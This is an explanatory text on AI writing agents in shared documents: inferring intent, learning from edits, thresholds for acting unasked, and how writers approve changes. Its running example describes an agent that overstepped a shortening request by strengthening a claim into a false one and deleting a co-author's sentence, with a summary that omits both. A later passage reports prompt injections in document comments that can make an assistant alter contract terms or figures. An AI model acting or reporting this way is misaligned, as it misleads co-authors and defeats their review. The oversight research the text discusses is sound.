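Scrolling up makes rereading the most likely explanation, but its probability is still below one half, so Ruth is slightly more likely to be doing something else. If a program passes on only the most likely state, as AToM CoWriter's predictor does, the main agent receives "rereading" whether the probability was 0.49 or 0.95.

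The result also depends on the writer. Suppose Tomasz rereads more often, so that his starting probabilities are 0.4 for thinking, 0.2 for being stuck and 0.4 for rereading. If he scrolls as Ruth does, he is 78% likely to be rereading. An agent that uses one set of probabilities for everybody in a shared document will therefore misread some writers more than others.

An agent can find out what a writer wants by asking, but questions interrupt the writing. Some of AToM CoWriter's agents could ask what the writer had in mind, but participants rarely used those agents. In Zhang and colleagues' prototype, writers instead describe their goals at the start of a session and specify when each agent would be relevant, such as when a claim lacks evidence. The software still has to judge whether a claim lacks evidence, but it no longer has to guess whether the writer cares about that. Whether a guess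 is good enough to act on depends on the consequences of being wrong.

### Learning from a writer's corrections

Corrections are a different kind of evidence because they show what a writer did with the agent's text. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework called PRELUDE for learning from them. PRELUDE measures the writer's effort in round *t* as the edit distance Δ(*y*ₜ, *y*ₜ′) between the agent's draft *y*ₜ and the corrected version *y*ₜ′. This is the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The aim is to minimize the total over all rounds, Σ Δ(*y*ₜ, *y*ₜ′).

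Their method, CIPHER, does this without retraining the language model:

1. It looks up the most similar documents from earlier rounds and the preferences it inferred from them, such as "bullet points" or "informal tone".
2. It merges these into one description and adds that to the instructions for the new draft.
3. If the writer then changes more than a set amount, it asks the language model what preference would best explain the changes and stores the answer.

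Because the stored preferences are in plain words, a writer could read and correct them.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER mainly on a writer simulated by the language model GPT-4, who had different preferences for different kinds of document. Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced the total amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. An agent that knew the right preferences from the start would have reduced it by 86% and 94% respectively. A simpler method, which kept learning one general preference for all documents, increased the editing of summaries by about 20%, so a wrong idea of what the writer wants can be worse than none.

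A small test gave CIPHER some support. Three people left 60% of its summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of summaries written with the right preference. But the researchers told the participants which preference to apply, so the test does not show that CIPHER can learn a real person's taste.

Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a more direct check with simpler learning methods in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. In their simulation, two methods did better than no learning after a single correction and then stopped improving. They then asked people to revise ten summaries each, for children or for busy managers, and analysed the results from 30 participants. Participants edited significantly less by the end with only one of the two methods. All eight participants in that group appeared to have only cut sentences, and Gröner and Chiou suspected fatigue.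 The amount of editing alone therefore doesn't show whether a writer is satisfied or tired.

The simulated writers were also poor substitutes for people. Their texts for children were nearly twice as long as people's. In one case the software correctly recorded that a participant had shortened a summary significantly, but not by how much, and its later summaries were no shorter. The study left out CIPHER's search for similar documents, so it was not a full replication of PRELUDE, but it does weaken the case for relying on simulated writers. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) goes further than CIPHER by training the language model itself on edit logs from one or many users, but it too tests personalization on simulated users.

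Corrections also don't always show what a writer prefers. According to Gröner and Chiou, critics of PRELUDE think that the agent's draft influences people's choices, so that they settle for something acceptable instead of what they would have written themselves. Some corrections also have nothing to do with taste. If Ruth changes "across the participating schools" back to "in seven of the eleven schools", the software might infer that she likes exact figures, when she may simply have seen that the new sentence was false.

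### Co-authors who want different things

All these ways of inferring what a writer wants become harder to use when a document has several authors. Suppose Ines leaves a comment beside her sentence on unspent money, asking for a line explaining why the charity had not spent it. Tomasz replies that the money should be reported on the separate form and the sentence should be cut. Ruth replies that she thinks the foundation will look for it in the report. Nobody responds after that, and the thread stays open.

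In a screenshot, this thread looks much like the comment in the handbook for teaching assistants. But that comment asked for one thing, and the person who submitted the screenshot found help with it useful. Here, software might infer the goal "Resolve the comment about unspent money", which it could achieve by either deleting the sentence or expanding it. The open thread is evidence that the authors disagree, not an instruction to do what any one of them proposes.

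An agent also can't tell from the text whose goal counts. Tomasz can edit the report and Ines no longer can, but she wrote the budget chapter. The latest reply doesn't settle the question, since whoever wrote it may just have been the last to log in. According to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, an agent needs an explicit rule for such conflicts. Training with one user and one objective doesn't provide such a rule, so a language model may instead favour the most assertive wording or the role that appears most often.

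Learning from edits can hide the same kind of conflict. If Ruth keeps adding caveats and Tomasz keeps removing them, a log without names looks like the work of one inconsistent writer. A method that merged their edits into a single preference might settle on "some caveats", which would suit neither. Keeping separate records for each person would avoid this, but wouldn't show whose preference should apply to a sentence they both sign.

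In some settings, people can agree on rules beforehand. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work for different people, gives the example of two organisations whose legal agents draft a shared contract. Neither side may overwrite the other's text, and disputed clauses go to human lawyers. These rules suit a contract because everyone knows who speaks for each party and that the parties' interests differ. Colleagues writing a grant report are less likely to have divided up the decisions so clearly.

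Ruth, Tomasz and Ines could still agree in a sentence or two, for example, that Tomasz sets the length of each chapter and that its author decides what it claims. The agent would then have to follow Tomasz's request for two pages, but could not delete the sentence about unspent money without Ines's consent. Without such an agreement, the agent could set out the three positions in the thread, or draft one version with the explanation and one without the sentence, and leave the existing text alone until the authors decide. It would also have to distinguish real requests from text in a comment that is only made to look like an instruction.

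## When an agent should act without being asked

An agent that has estimated what a writer wants must still decide what to do. If Ruth is probably stuck, the agent could change her text, offer help or leave her alone. Researchers studying office software worked out a way to choose between these options long before language models could write.

### Acting, asking and staying silent

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described programs in which either the person or the software can start a task. Researchers at the time disagreed about whether to build agents that act for people or better tools that people operate themselves. Horvitz wanted to combine the two. His example was LookOut, an add-on for the email program Outlook. LookOut read each message that the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on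 the estimate, it drafted an appointment, asked first, or did nothing.

Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the foundation allows two pages for results, Ruth's chapter takes up three, and an agent considers shortening it without being asked. Let *p* be the probability that Ruth wants it shortened now. The values below are invented.

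| What the agent does | Value if Ruth wants the cut | Value if she does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortens the chapter | 10 | −30 | 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30 |
| Asks her first | 8 | −2 | 8*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An unwanted cut scores −30 because Ruth has to find the missing text and put it back. Asking about a wanted cut scores 8 instead of 10 because she has to stop and answer.

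Asking is better than doing nothing when 10*p* − 2 > 0, or *p* > 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 40*p* − 30 > 10*p* − 2, or *p* > 28/30 (about 0.93). The agent should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.93, and act without asking only when it is above 0.93.

The upper threshold is high because asking first gets most of the benefit of acting. Skipping the question gains 2 if the agent is right and loses 28 if it is wrong, so the agent should skip it only when the odds of being right are better than 14 to 1. If the agent could not ask, it should act whenever its probability of being right is above 0.75. At *p* = 0.8, for example, doing nothing is worth 0, acting is worth 2, and asking is worth 6.

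The values change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Doing nothing does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Even a threshold set directly implies a judgement about harm and benefit. If a writer lets an agent choose only between acting and doing nothing, and sets the threshold at 0.9, the writer is treating a wrong edit as nine times as bad as a right one is good.

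An agent can also do less when it is unsure. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. A writing agent could mark the passages that look easiest to cut without cutting them.

### When colleagues bear the cost

Horvitz's model has one user, who gets both the benefit and the harm. In a shared document, the person who wanted an edit may gain from it, but a mistake harms everyone. Suppose Ruth, Tomasz and Ines each lose 30 from a bad cut to the results chapter, because all three sign the report, but only Ruth gains from a good one. Acting is now worth 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*), and the threshold for acting rises to 88/90, about 0.98. With *n* co-authors, the threshold is 1 − 1/(15*n*). For a team of ten, the agent should act unasked only if it expects to be wrong less than once in 150 edits.

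The interruption from a question can spread in the same way. If the agent asks in a comment that notifies the whole team, it may interrupt three people instead of just Ruth.

| Who gains and who loses | Ask above | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth alone gains or loses | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| A wrong cut costs all three, and only Ruth sees the question | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| A wrong cut costs all three, and so does an unwanted question | 0.43 | 0.98 |
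| All three gain and lose equally | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The last row is the same as the first because multiplying every value by three changes no comparison. The thresholds rise because of the imbalance between those who gain and those who lose, not because of the number of co-authors itself.

### What the model leaves out

An agent rarely has the values this calculation needs. It hasn't been told that a wrong cut means a loss of 30 for Ruth, and if the true figure were 10, it should act whenever its probability is above 0.8. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes test questions that state the loss from one kind of error and withhold the loss from the other. The correct answer is to give a probability, name the missing value and make no decision, because the threshold can't be calculated without it. A writing agent that lacks such a value could still choose the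 option that would do the least damage if wrong.

The model also treats wanting help as a single fact, but a writer may need help and still not want it from a machine at that moment. *PRISM* (2026) therefore uses separate probabilities for needing help (*p*need) and accepting it. The agent should offer help if the probability of acceptance is at least *C*FA/(*C*FA + *p*need × *C*FN), where *C*FA is the penalty for a false alarm and *C*FN is the penalty for missing someone who needed help. With penalties of 2 and 8, as in the choice between asking Ruth and staying silent, the threshold is 0.2 if she certainly needs help and 0.33 if there is a 50% chance that she does.

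Both formulas assume that the agent's probabilities are well calibrated, so that when it gives a probability of 0.9, it is right nine times in ten. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026), one agent's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 34 percentage points before correction. If an agent puts *p* at 0.95 when it is really 0.6, it will shorten Ruth's chapter at an expected loss of 6, although asking would have gained 4. Developers can partly avoid the problem by finding a good threshold through trial and error. In the paper's tests, the best threshold chosen in hindsight did little better than the one already in use. But a threshold calculated from gains and losses is reliable only to the extent that the agent's probabilities are accurate.

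Finally, the model covers one decision at a time, while an agent may face a hundred in an hour. If people seldom want help, an agent that never speaks will nearly always be right, which is why *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends counting false interventions per hour as well as accuracy. Suppose an agent considers helping Ruth every 30 seconds and she wants help twice in an hour. An agent that never speaks is then right in 118 of 120 cases. A more useful agent might catch both moments but also interrupt her wrongly in 5% of the others, about six times. With the values in the example, the two good offers gain 16 and the six bad ones lose 12, so the agent seems worth having, but only if the sixth interruption annoys her no more than the first.

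### Triggers and conditions

Proactive writing tools often follow a simpler rule and wait for a trigger, an event such as a pause or a save that makes the agent consider acting. The prototype that Lehmann and colleagues built for teams has five automatic triggers, chosen after a survey of 16 academic writers. An agent can run every five minutes once someone has opened the document, after two minutes of inactivity, when the last person leaves, when somebody saves, or after several people have typed. The teams used these triggers for only 7 of their 67 tasks and ran the rest by hand.

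Fixed triggers suit jobs that don't depend on what the writer is thinking, such as checking references after each save. They work less well for help with ideas, since a pause can mean several things. Yoshida and colleagues still used a simple pause as the trigger in AToM CoWriter, their story-writing program, so that they could study which help to offer without also testing a new way to time it.

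In the prototype by Zhang and colleagues, an agent, or "thought partner", acts when a trigger occurs and the conditions the writer set for it are met. An evidence partner, for instance, might respond to a pause only if the writer has just made a claim that needs an example. The trigger can be a five-second pause, one idle second after the end of a sentence, or five idle seconds after the writer selects text. Writers can change these times.

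At each trigger, the software sends a language model the draft, the writer's goal for the session, the cursor position and the last 15 seconds of keystrokes. The model checks the conditions the writer set and chooses up to two partners, or none. This takes less than a second. A small tag with the partner's name and an emoji then appears in the side panel, level with the cursor. The suggestion takes about eight more seconds to generate.

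This design replaces Horvitz's thresholds with a judgement about whether a condition holds. The software never estimates how much harm a mistake would do, but it limits that harm by only offering help. A partner changes the text only if the writer opens its suggestion and clicks a button to have it written, and the writer can still undo the change.

### A week with proactive partners

Zhang and colleagues gave the prototype to 16 employees of a large software company for a week. The participants could write anything that wasn't confidential, and produced 66 texts averaging about 390 words.

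Participants created 54 partners. Most were meant to help with thinking: 14 looked for evidence or background knowledge, 12 helped with arguments, 10 challenged the writer's view and 7 suggested ideas. The other 11 worked on language. Some participants pictured the finished text and asked what expertise it would take to write it, while others started from their usual difficulties. They chose triggers loosely, enabling all three for 31 partners, and used the conditions to specify when a partner should act. For example, one partner was to make the language more businesslike when it became too casual, and another was to suggest a character's thoughts when it would help to know them.

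The partners offered help 1,100 times. Participants ignored more than half of the offers, and their response to the rest depended heavily on what had triggered the offer.

| Trigger | Offers | Ignored | Opened for inspiration only | Asked the partner to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| End of sentence | 295 | 55.9% | 15.3% | 28.8% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35.2% | 10.3% | 54.5% |
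| All | 1,100 | 58.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |

A writer who selects a passage has already shown where the problem is, so an agent that offers help is close to answering a request. An agent can infer much less from a pause. When participants had a partner write something, they kept the result 84% of the time. They were more reluctant to have partners meant to challenge them write text, because they often wanted only the question.

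Offers can be worth making even if people ignore 58% of them. With the invented values for Ruth, an offer is justified if she wants more than one in five, and these participants opened 42%. But they may not have wanted every suggestion they opened, and the calculation depends on bad offers doing very little harm.

Writers could easily ignore an unwanted suggestion because its tag disappeared if they kept typing and faded after 15 seconds. In interviews, they said the tag's small size and position outside the main text made it less intrusive. They also generally preferred questions to instructions. Each suggestion began with a description of what the writer seemed to be doing, followed by a question, such as how a particular anecdote might illustrate the point. Several writers found the description reassuring because it showed whether the partner had understood them, but one said it only repeated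 what she already knew. Questions worked badly when writers didn't know enough to answer them. One participant said that if she had missed something, the partner needed to tell her what it was.

The participants rated the help 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness. However, all of them already used AI for writing at least once a week, and the study had no comparison group. Every partner used the same kind of tag and the same form of question, so the preferences for both come from interviews, not from a test of alternatives.

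### A person in the agent's place

If software times its suggestions badly because it doesn't understand well what writers are doing, a human observer might do better. *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a person secretly or openly does the work of a machine that does not yet exist. In each of 15 pairs of people interested in fiction, one person outlined two stories, for 45 minutes each, while the other played a proactive AI. These "wizards" could watch the writer's face and screen and hear the writer think aloud. A language model drafted suggestions, which the wizards could send, edit or replace.

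In one session, the wizard sent sentences that continued the story, and the writer could add them with a click. In the other, the wizard sent questions and ideas that the writer could not paste in. Writers reported significantly more autonomy and ownership with the questions and ideas, but also more mental effort and time pressure. They felt the AI had contributed more when it supplied sentences. Accepting more suggestions was associated with a weaker sense of autonomy.

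Some writers still reported both a large AI contribution and strong autonomy. Yin and colleagues think the suggestions in these sessions inspired writers to develop their own ideas. They estimate this by comparing how much new vocabulary entered the story with how closely the text resembled the suggestions. New vocabulary is a weak sign of creativity, since a writer who changes the subject also uses new words.

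After a suggestion, writers wrote about 1.2 times as fast as their average for the session. Yin and colleagues conclude that the suggestions got them writing again, and 8 of the 15 writers said in interviews that the suggestions were especially useful when they were blocked. But wizards often waited for a pause, and writers tend to speed up after a pause anyway. The study had no session without suggestions, so it can't show how much of the increase was due to them. Its method for removing pasted sentences from the count could also miss short ones.

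The wizards looked for frowns and long pauses. One waited until the writer was halfway through, to understand the plot, and sent fewer suggestions after a run of rejections. Writers still complained of interruptions. Many suggestions also arrived late. One writer said she got ideas for changing the plot after she had written past the point where she could use them. Part of the delay came from the wizard's reading and editing, which software would avoid. The wizards were also ordinary participants with no special training. Even so, seeing a writer's face and hearing them think aloud was not enough to make unasked help reliably welcome.

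### Should an agent wait for a request?

One response is to let the writer decide when AI enters the work, so the agent doesn't have to predict the right moment. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) recommends that writing tools make suggestions only on request and avoid automatic completions, pop-ups and timed interruptions. In Horvitz's terms, a request raises *p* almost to 1. The agent then knows that the writer wants help, although it may still misunderstand what kind.

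Zhang, Bu and Dhillon built an editor that gives AI help only on request and tested it with 176 people. The study did not test unasked help, so its results cannot show that help on request is better. Writers still felt less ownership than when they wrote alone. The researchers also acknowledge that people have to remember that help is available and may miss useful suggestions.

A stronger objection from supporters of proactive help is that writers don't always notice when they need it. One participant in the week-long study said of chatbots, "sometimes it's like I don't even know what question to ask". Another had been arguing one side of a question and realised it only because of a partner's suggestion. Silence could annoy people too, and one participant remembered a time when a partner should have spoken up and didn't.

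This objection matters more for some problems than for others. Writers know when they can't find the right phrase and can ask for help, but they usually have no reason to ask when they have overlooked a counterargument or repeated a false claim. Tomasz thought the claim about reading scores was true when he copied it into the summary. An on-demand checker would have helped only if he had thought to run it, whereas a proactive agent with access to the schools' scores could have pointed out the mismatch.

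An agent can act unasked without changing the text, and on this point the two positions are closer than they look. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon accept optional proactive help in some settings if writers can easily control it and switch it off. Zhang and colleagues, who favour proactive help, conclude that inserting or rewriting text should remain a deliberate choice by the writer. LookOut already had a setting between the two. In its manual mode, it could show a red check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have acted. Users could point at the icon to see the proposed action, but LookOut did not carry it out until they clicked.

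The remaining disagreement is about whether frequent offers are worth the attention they take. Resolving it would require an experiment that gives writers the same help both unasked and on request, which neither study did. For co-authors, it also matters who receives the offers. If Tomasz turns on an agent that posts its suggestions as comments, Ruth and Ines are interrupted too. With private tags like those in the thought-partner prototype, each of them could decide whether to have an agent offer suggestions unasked.

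## How writers direct an agent and approve its changes

A writer who asks an agent for help has to tell it what to do and then judge what it did. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how software developers supervise coding agents. They set limits before handing over a task, plan the work with the agent, watch it run and review the result. Writers have roughly the same options, though few products offer all of them.

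### Selections, comments and standing instructions

Selecting a passage is the quickest way to limit what an agent can change. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, says its Word add-in changes only the selected text and keeps the surrounding styles and numbering. If Tomasz had selected the results chapter in a tool like this, the agent should have left Ines's sentence about unspent money alone. It could still have rewritten Ruth's sentence about reading scores, which was in that chapter.

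A comment also attaches a request to a passage, where co-authors can read it. Claude for Word can go through comment threads one at a time, edit the text each refers to, and reply with a note on what it changed. Ruth would then find the request, the change and the explanation in one place. Gemini's comment tools in Google Docs, available since July 2026, can also draft replies.

Anthropic gives "Work through my open comments" as an example instruction for Claude. It works well when each comment contains a single request, which isn't the case in the open thread about the unspent money.

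Many requests go into a chat panel, where co-authors can't see them. According to Digital Matters' *Claude for Google Workspace* (2026), an article for charities that draws on Anthropic's help pages, Claude's add-on for Google Docs keeps the chat history in the user's browser. The add-on can't read comments, but Claude can read them through Anthropic's separate connectors, which let people edit Google files from the Claude app.

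An agent that reads comments may also read prompt injections, which are instructions for an AI system that a stranger has hidden in text it will process. Anthropic warns that comments, tracked changes, headers and footers can all contain them, and says that testing has found ways to make Claude for Word alter contract terms or financial figures. It advises people to use the add-in only with documents they trust, which is awkward for anyone who works with files from outside, such as a funder's report template.

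Standing instructions apply to every task, so the writer doesn't have to repeat them. Claude for Word has a settings field for preferences such as a formal tone or a citation style. Tomasz could use it to tell the agent never to change a number, but his settings would not apply to an agent that Ruth starts from her own account. When somebody else has written the instructions, people may not know what they are. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* used agents that another team had probably configured, and knew the instructions only by their effects.

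### A plan inside the document

A short instruction leaves the agent to decide how to do the work. Some newer tools show the writer those decisions first, as a plan. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan in the document, where the writer can edit it like any other list.

Cocoa is meant for researchers exploring a question in their project notes. A researcher highlights the question, and the agent reads the whole document and offers several plans. The plan the researcher chooses appears below the question as a list of steps, such as finding papers on a topic or comparing their methods. The researcher can rewrite, add or delete steps, and a switch beside each one assigns it to the researcher or the agent. If an edit changes the direction of the work, Cocoa replaces the later steps to fit.

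The researcher then runs the plan in one go or step by step. When Cocoa reaches a step assigned to the researcher, it stops and highlights the step in orange. The results of each step appear in a side panel, where the researcher can remove irrelevant papers or add missing ones before the agent continues. The agent places the final result in a collapsed panel below the plan, and the researcher copies out whatever is useful. Cocoa therefore doesn't rewrite existing prose, so its mistakes are easier to contain than those of a tool that edits a finished chapter.

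Feng and colleagues tested Cocoa with 16 researchers in computer science and related fields. Each worked on two open questions from their own projects, one with Cocoa and one with a chat window that used the same agent. Sessions lasted about 25 minutes.

| | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent inspecting the agent's output | 33.6% | 54.1% |
| Time spent planning, or asking for new output | 21.5% | 17.4% |
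| Time spent changing output or doing one's own steps | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| "I could easily steer the system" (median, out of 5) | 4 | 3 |
| Ease of use (median, out of 5) | 4 | 4.5 |
| Usefulness of the results (median, out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.5 |

No participant rated Cocoa as harder to steer than the chat. The difference in ease of use was not statistically significant, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a real difference. Cocoa let users edit the plan and correct results directly, while the chat allowed neither, so the comparison can't show which feature helped. Feng and colleagues suggest comparing Cocoa with simpler versions of itself.

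The researchers see the drop in time spent inspecting output as a shift from passive reading to active steering, but it might also mean that people checked less. The ratings can't settle this because they measure whether people felt in control and found the results useful, not whether they caught mistakes. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15. They left most steps unedited, which could mean that the plans were good or that people didn't look at them closely.

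In the lab, most participants assigned every step to the agent. Some were curious about what it could do, and one said there was too little time to do any steps without it. Seven participants then used Cocoa in their own work for a week and kept more steps for themselves, usually strategic decisions, arguments and close reading. One often kept the last step because it involved the project's main new idea and this participant didn't trust the agent with it. The study suggests that people need some practice before they can divide work sensibly with an agent, although these seven had volunteered to continue and there was no comparison group.

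In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), 24 people tried a mode in which they agreed on a plan with a spreadsheet agent before it did anything. The mode changed what information they exchanged with the agent and improved their view of the collaboration. The findings informed Plan Mode in Microsoft's Excel Copilot. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) looks at how people correct a plan. Its prototype, AMBIPOM, lets them comment on one part of a plan or restructure it at a high level, as well as give general feedback and make small edits by hand.

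Suppose Tomasz's agent had first shown him this plan:

1. Merge the two paragraphs on attendance.
2. Shorten the description of each reading club.
3. Replace detailed school results with general statements.
4. Remove the sentence on unspent money, which belongs on the separate form.

He would probably have deleted step 4, since he had asked only about the results chapter. Step 3 might have worried him too, but it sounds reasonable, and the plan doesn't contain the sentence "Reading scores rose across the participating schools". A plan is useful for showing which parts of a document an agent intends to change, but it can't show the exact wording because the agent hasn't written it yet.

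### Watching, pausing and taking over

Once the agent starts, a progress display can show whether it is following the plan. Microsoft says Copilot lists its steps in a sidebar like a to-do list, according to AI Directory, a website about AI tools. Cocoa marks each step as waiting, running, complete or in need of the user. It also has a button that pauses the agent after the current step.

Several of Cocoa's users preferred to go step by step because an error in an early list of papers would have spoiled all the later work based on it. Others let the agent run so they could think about something else, knowing they could return to a step later. Both approaches are sensible when the agent's work stays in a side panel. But if the agent edits the report directly, a colleague may read or copy a bad sentence before anyone fixes it.

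People can also edit a document while an agent is working in it. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that Claude rereads the current content before each change, which reduces the risk of edits based on an outdated version. The guide still tells users to check the result in a busy file.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) makes the strongest case for involving users while an agent works. Its agent, PISTA, splits a task into small actions, records each decision in the spreadsheet's cells, and lets the user intervene at every step. Sixteen people used both PISTA and an ordinary agent. With PISTA, they found errors that, according to the paper, a review at the end would have missed, and they felt they co-owned the result. The paper concludes that users need to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than get better tools for reviewing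 finished work.

Sixteen people is a small sample for such a broad conclusion. Spreadsheets also suit this approach particularly well, because one wrong formula can spoil every cell that depends on it, and the final numbers may still look normal. But many edits to a report are independent of each other, so a writer loses less by checking them at the end. Taking part in every decision also uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, which matters to a writer like Tomasz, who gave his agent the job because he wanted to go home.

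### What Claude and Copilot do by default

Products for the same kind of work have opposite approval modes by default.

| Tool | What happens to an edit by default | What people can change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's add-on for Google Docs | It waits for the user's approval | Users can switch to "Accept all edits" |
| Claude's connectors for Google files | It waits for the user's approval | On business plans, owners can let members skip the question for certain actions |
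| Copilot in Word | It goes into the document | Users can turn on Track Changes or turn off direct editing |

Anthropic's *Claude now works with Google Docs, Sheets, and Slides* (2026) describes the add-on, which the company released as a test version on 6 October. In the default mode, "Ask before edits", Claude summarizes each change on a card and waits for approval. For larger rewrites, it can offer suggestion cards that highlight the relevant passage, and the user applies or dismisses each one. In "Accept all edits" mode, Claude works through the task without stopping, though Digital Matters adds that Claude still asks before it inserts a link or an image from the web, or changes who has access to the file.

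Office Watch's *Copilot Can Now Actually Do the Work in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint* confirms that Copilot in Word now makes changes itself by default. Microsoft promises in *Copilot can edit your document by default in Word* (2026) that users can review and reverse all of these changes. Its earlier roadmap entry, *Agent mode in Word enables conversational support to create, edit and refine* (2025), also describes an agent that asks questions when necessary and recaps its actions afterwards.

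Microsoft (2026) says that Copilot has also worked with tracked changes and comments since June 2026. Neowin's *Microsoft Word's Copilot just got much smarter at handling complex edits* reports that Copilot's edits are visible by default and that users can turn on Track Changes through Copilot. If they don't, Copilot seems to edit the text directly. Claude for Word also has a tracked changes mode, and Anthropic advises users to review every edit before accepting it.

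With Copilot's default, Ruth would have found the new sentence already in the report on Friday. With Claude's default in Google Docs, the agent would have stopped for approval at its first proposed change on Thursday evening, and Tomasz would have had to stay at his desk or leave the job unfinished. A strict setting protects the text only while people tolerate it, and they can switch to the looser one in the same tool.

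How a tool displays a change also affects what a reviewer notices. Tracked changes show deleted and inserted words in place, which is clear for a single word but hard to follow in a heavily revised paragraph. Two versions side by side are easier to read as prose, but small differences are easier to miss unless the software highlights them. A summary card explains the purpose of a change, but the agent that made the change also wrote the explanation.

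### Approval without checking

Clicking "accept" doesn't show that anyone compared the two versions. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied what people do when an agent's work looks right but isn't. In its first study, 12 people accepted plausible results without examining them thoroughly and realised this only afterwards.

In a second study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. Its work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes contained a silent defect, an error with no obvious sign of failure. The researchers recorded what participants did and where they looked, took physiological measurements, and asked about their confidence. Participants who missed a silent defect were often highly confident. Some made only general checks, some never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect, and others had that evidence but misinterpreted it.

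All three mistakes are easy to imagine in a report, and only the first is a failure to read carefully. Tomasz might check the sentence about reading scores only for grammar and length, which it would pass. He might not open the file with the scores, which would show that four of the eleven schools had not improved. Or he might open it, see many rising scores and decide that "across the participating schools" was close enough.

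The results may not transfer exactly from programming to writing. A writer who knows the subject may notice a false claim immediately, while code often has to run before its faults appear. But a programmer can run a test, and writers have no equivalent way to check whether a paragraph overstates its evidence.

An approver also needs to know what each change was for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that approvers have to judge each decision as an expert would, foresee side effects, and remember the agent's plan and earlier actions. It says current interfaces aren't designed to support that load on memory and attention. This argument is about what the job requires and doesn't measure how often people fail at it. A writer deciding on change 31 of 40 may well have forgotten change 6, even if the two contradict each other.

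### The time it takes to review forty changes

A rough calculation shows why people approve changes they haven't checked. Suppose, using invented times, that Tomasz needs 25 seconds to read the old and new wording of a change and decide, and that one change in ten also needs a three-minute check against a source, such as the file of test scores. Reviewing *n* changes takes 25*n* + 0.1 × 180*n* = 43*n* seconds.

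| Proposed changes | Reading and deciding | Checking sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 40 | 17 minutes | 12 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 200 | 83 minutes | 60 minutes | 2 hours 23 minutes |

Review time grows in proportion to the number of changes, but a person can get another forty from an agent with little effort. If Ruth, Tomasz and Ines each review all forty, it takes 86 minutes of the charity's staff time in total. The formula also assumes that reviewers give the last change as much attention as the first, when they probably give it less.

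Some real workloads leave less time than this. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the organisers told participants that university rules required a human to check an AI system's grading, and gave them 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. At that pace, Tomasz would finish his forty changes in under ten minutes, which isn't enough time even to read them at the speed assumed above. The workshops show how easily a required human check can become a quick look, but they don't show how long careful checking takes, because the time limit was part of an exercise for designing better tools.

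Careful reading doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch every bad change either. If a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, the chance of catching them all is 81% for two bad changes and about 35% for ten.

#### Batches

Developers can save people time by letting them approve changes in groups. In Tom's Guide's *Claude just landed in Google Docs, Sheets and Slides*, a reviewer asked Claude to edit a long document for clarity and concision, then applied all its recommended changes with one click. The reviewer was impressed that it kept the most important information. If 25 of Tomasz's changes only shorten sentences or correct punctuation, and he spends 5 seconds on each instead of 25, he saves more than eight minutes. But "Reading scores rose across the participating schools" is shorter than Ruth's sentence, so software could easily group it with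 the changes that only shorten sentences.

Approving every change separately has its own risk, because some changes depend on each other. Suppose the agent moves Ruth's definition of a "regular reader" from the main text to a footnote, and the editor presents this as a deletion and an insertion. If Tomasz accepts the deletion but rejects the insertion, the definition disappears, which the agent didn't propose and Tomasz didn't intend. The editor should therefore put changes that depend on each other in the same batch, even when they are of different kinds.

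#### Summaries

A summary takes less time to read than the changes it covers, but it can leave some out. For the grant report, "Shortened the results chapter to two pages and moved financial details to the separate form" would be mostly accurate. But it would omit that the agent had made the claim about reading scores stronger and had deleted the sentence about unspent money without copying it to the form. A writer who read only the summary would approve both changes without knowing about them.

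*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) suggests more useful information to show. Software could predict a task's requirements, track whether the agent has met each one, and list the assumptions it made. From a note such as "Assumed that somebody has entered the unspent money on the separate form", Ines would know exactly what to check. In the study, however, people did this work instead of software. A working version would need automated judges, which may miss an assumption or wrongly report that the agent has met a requirement. The study also covered a different kind of work. Its participants, all employees of one large technology company, checked the answers of an agent that uses a computer.

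#### Questions about risky changes

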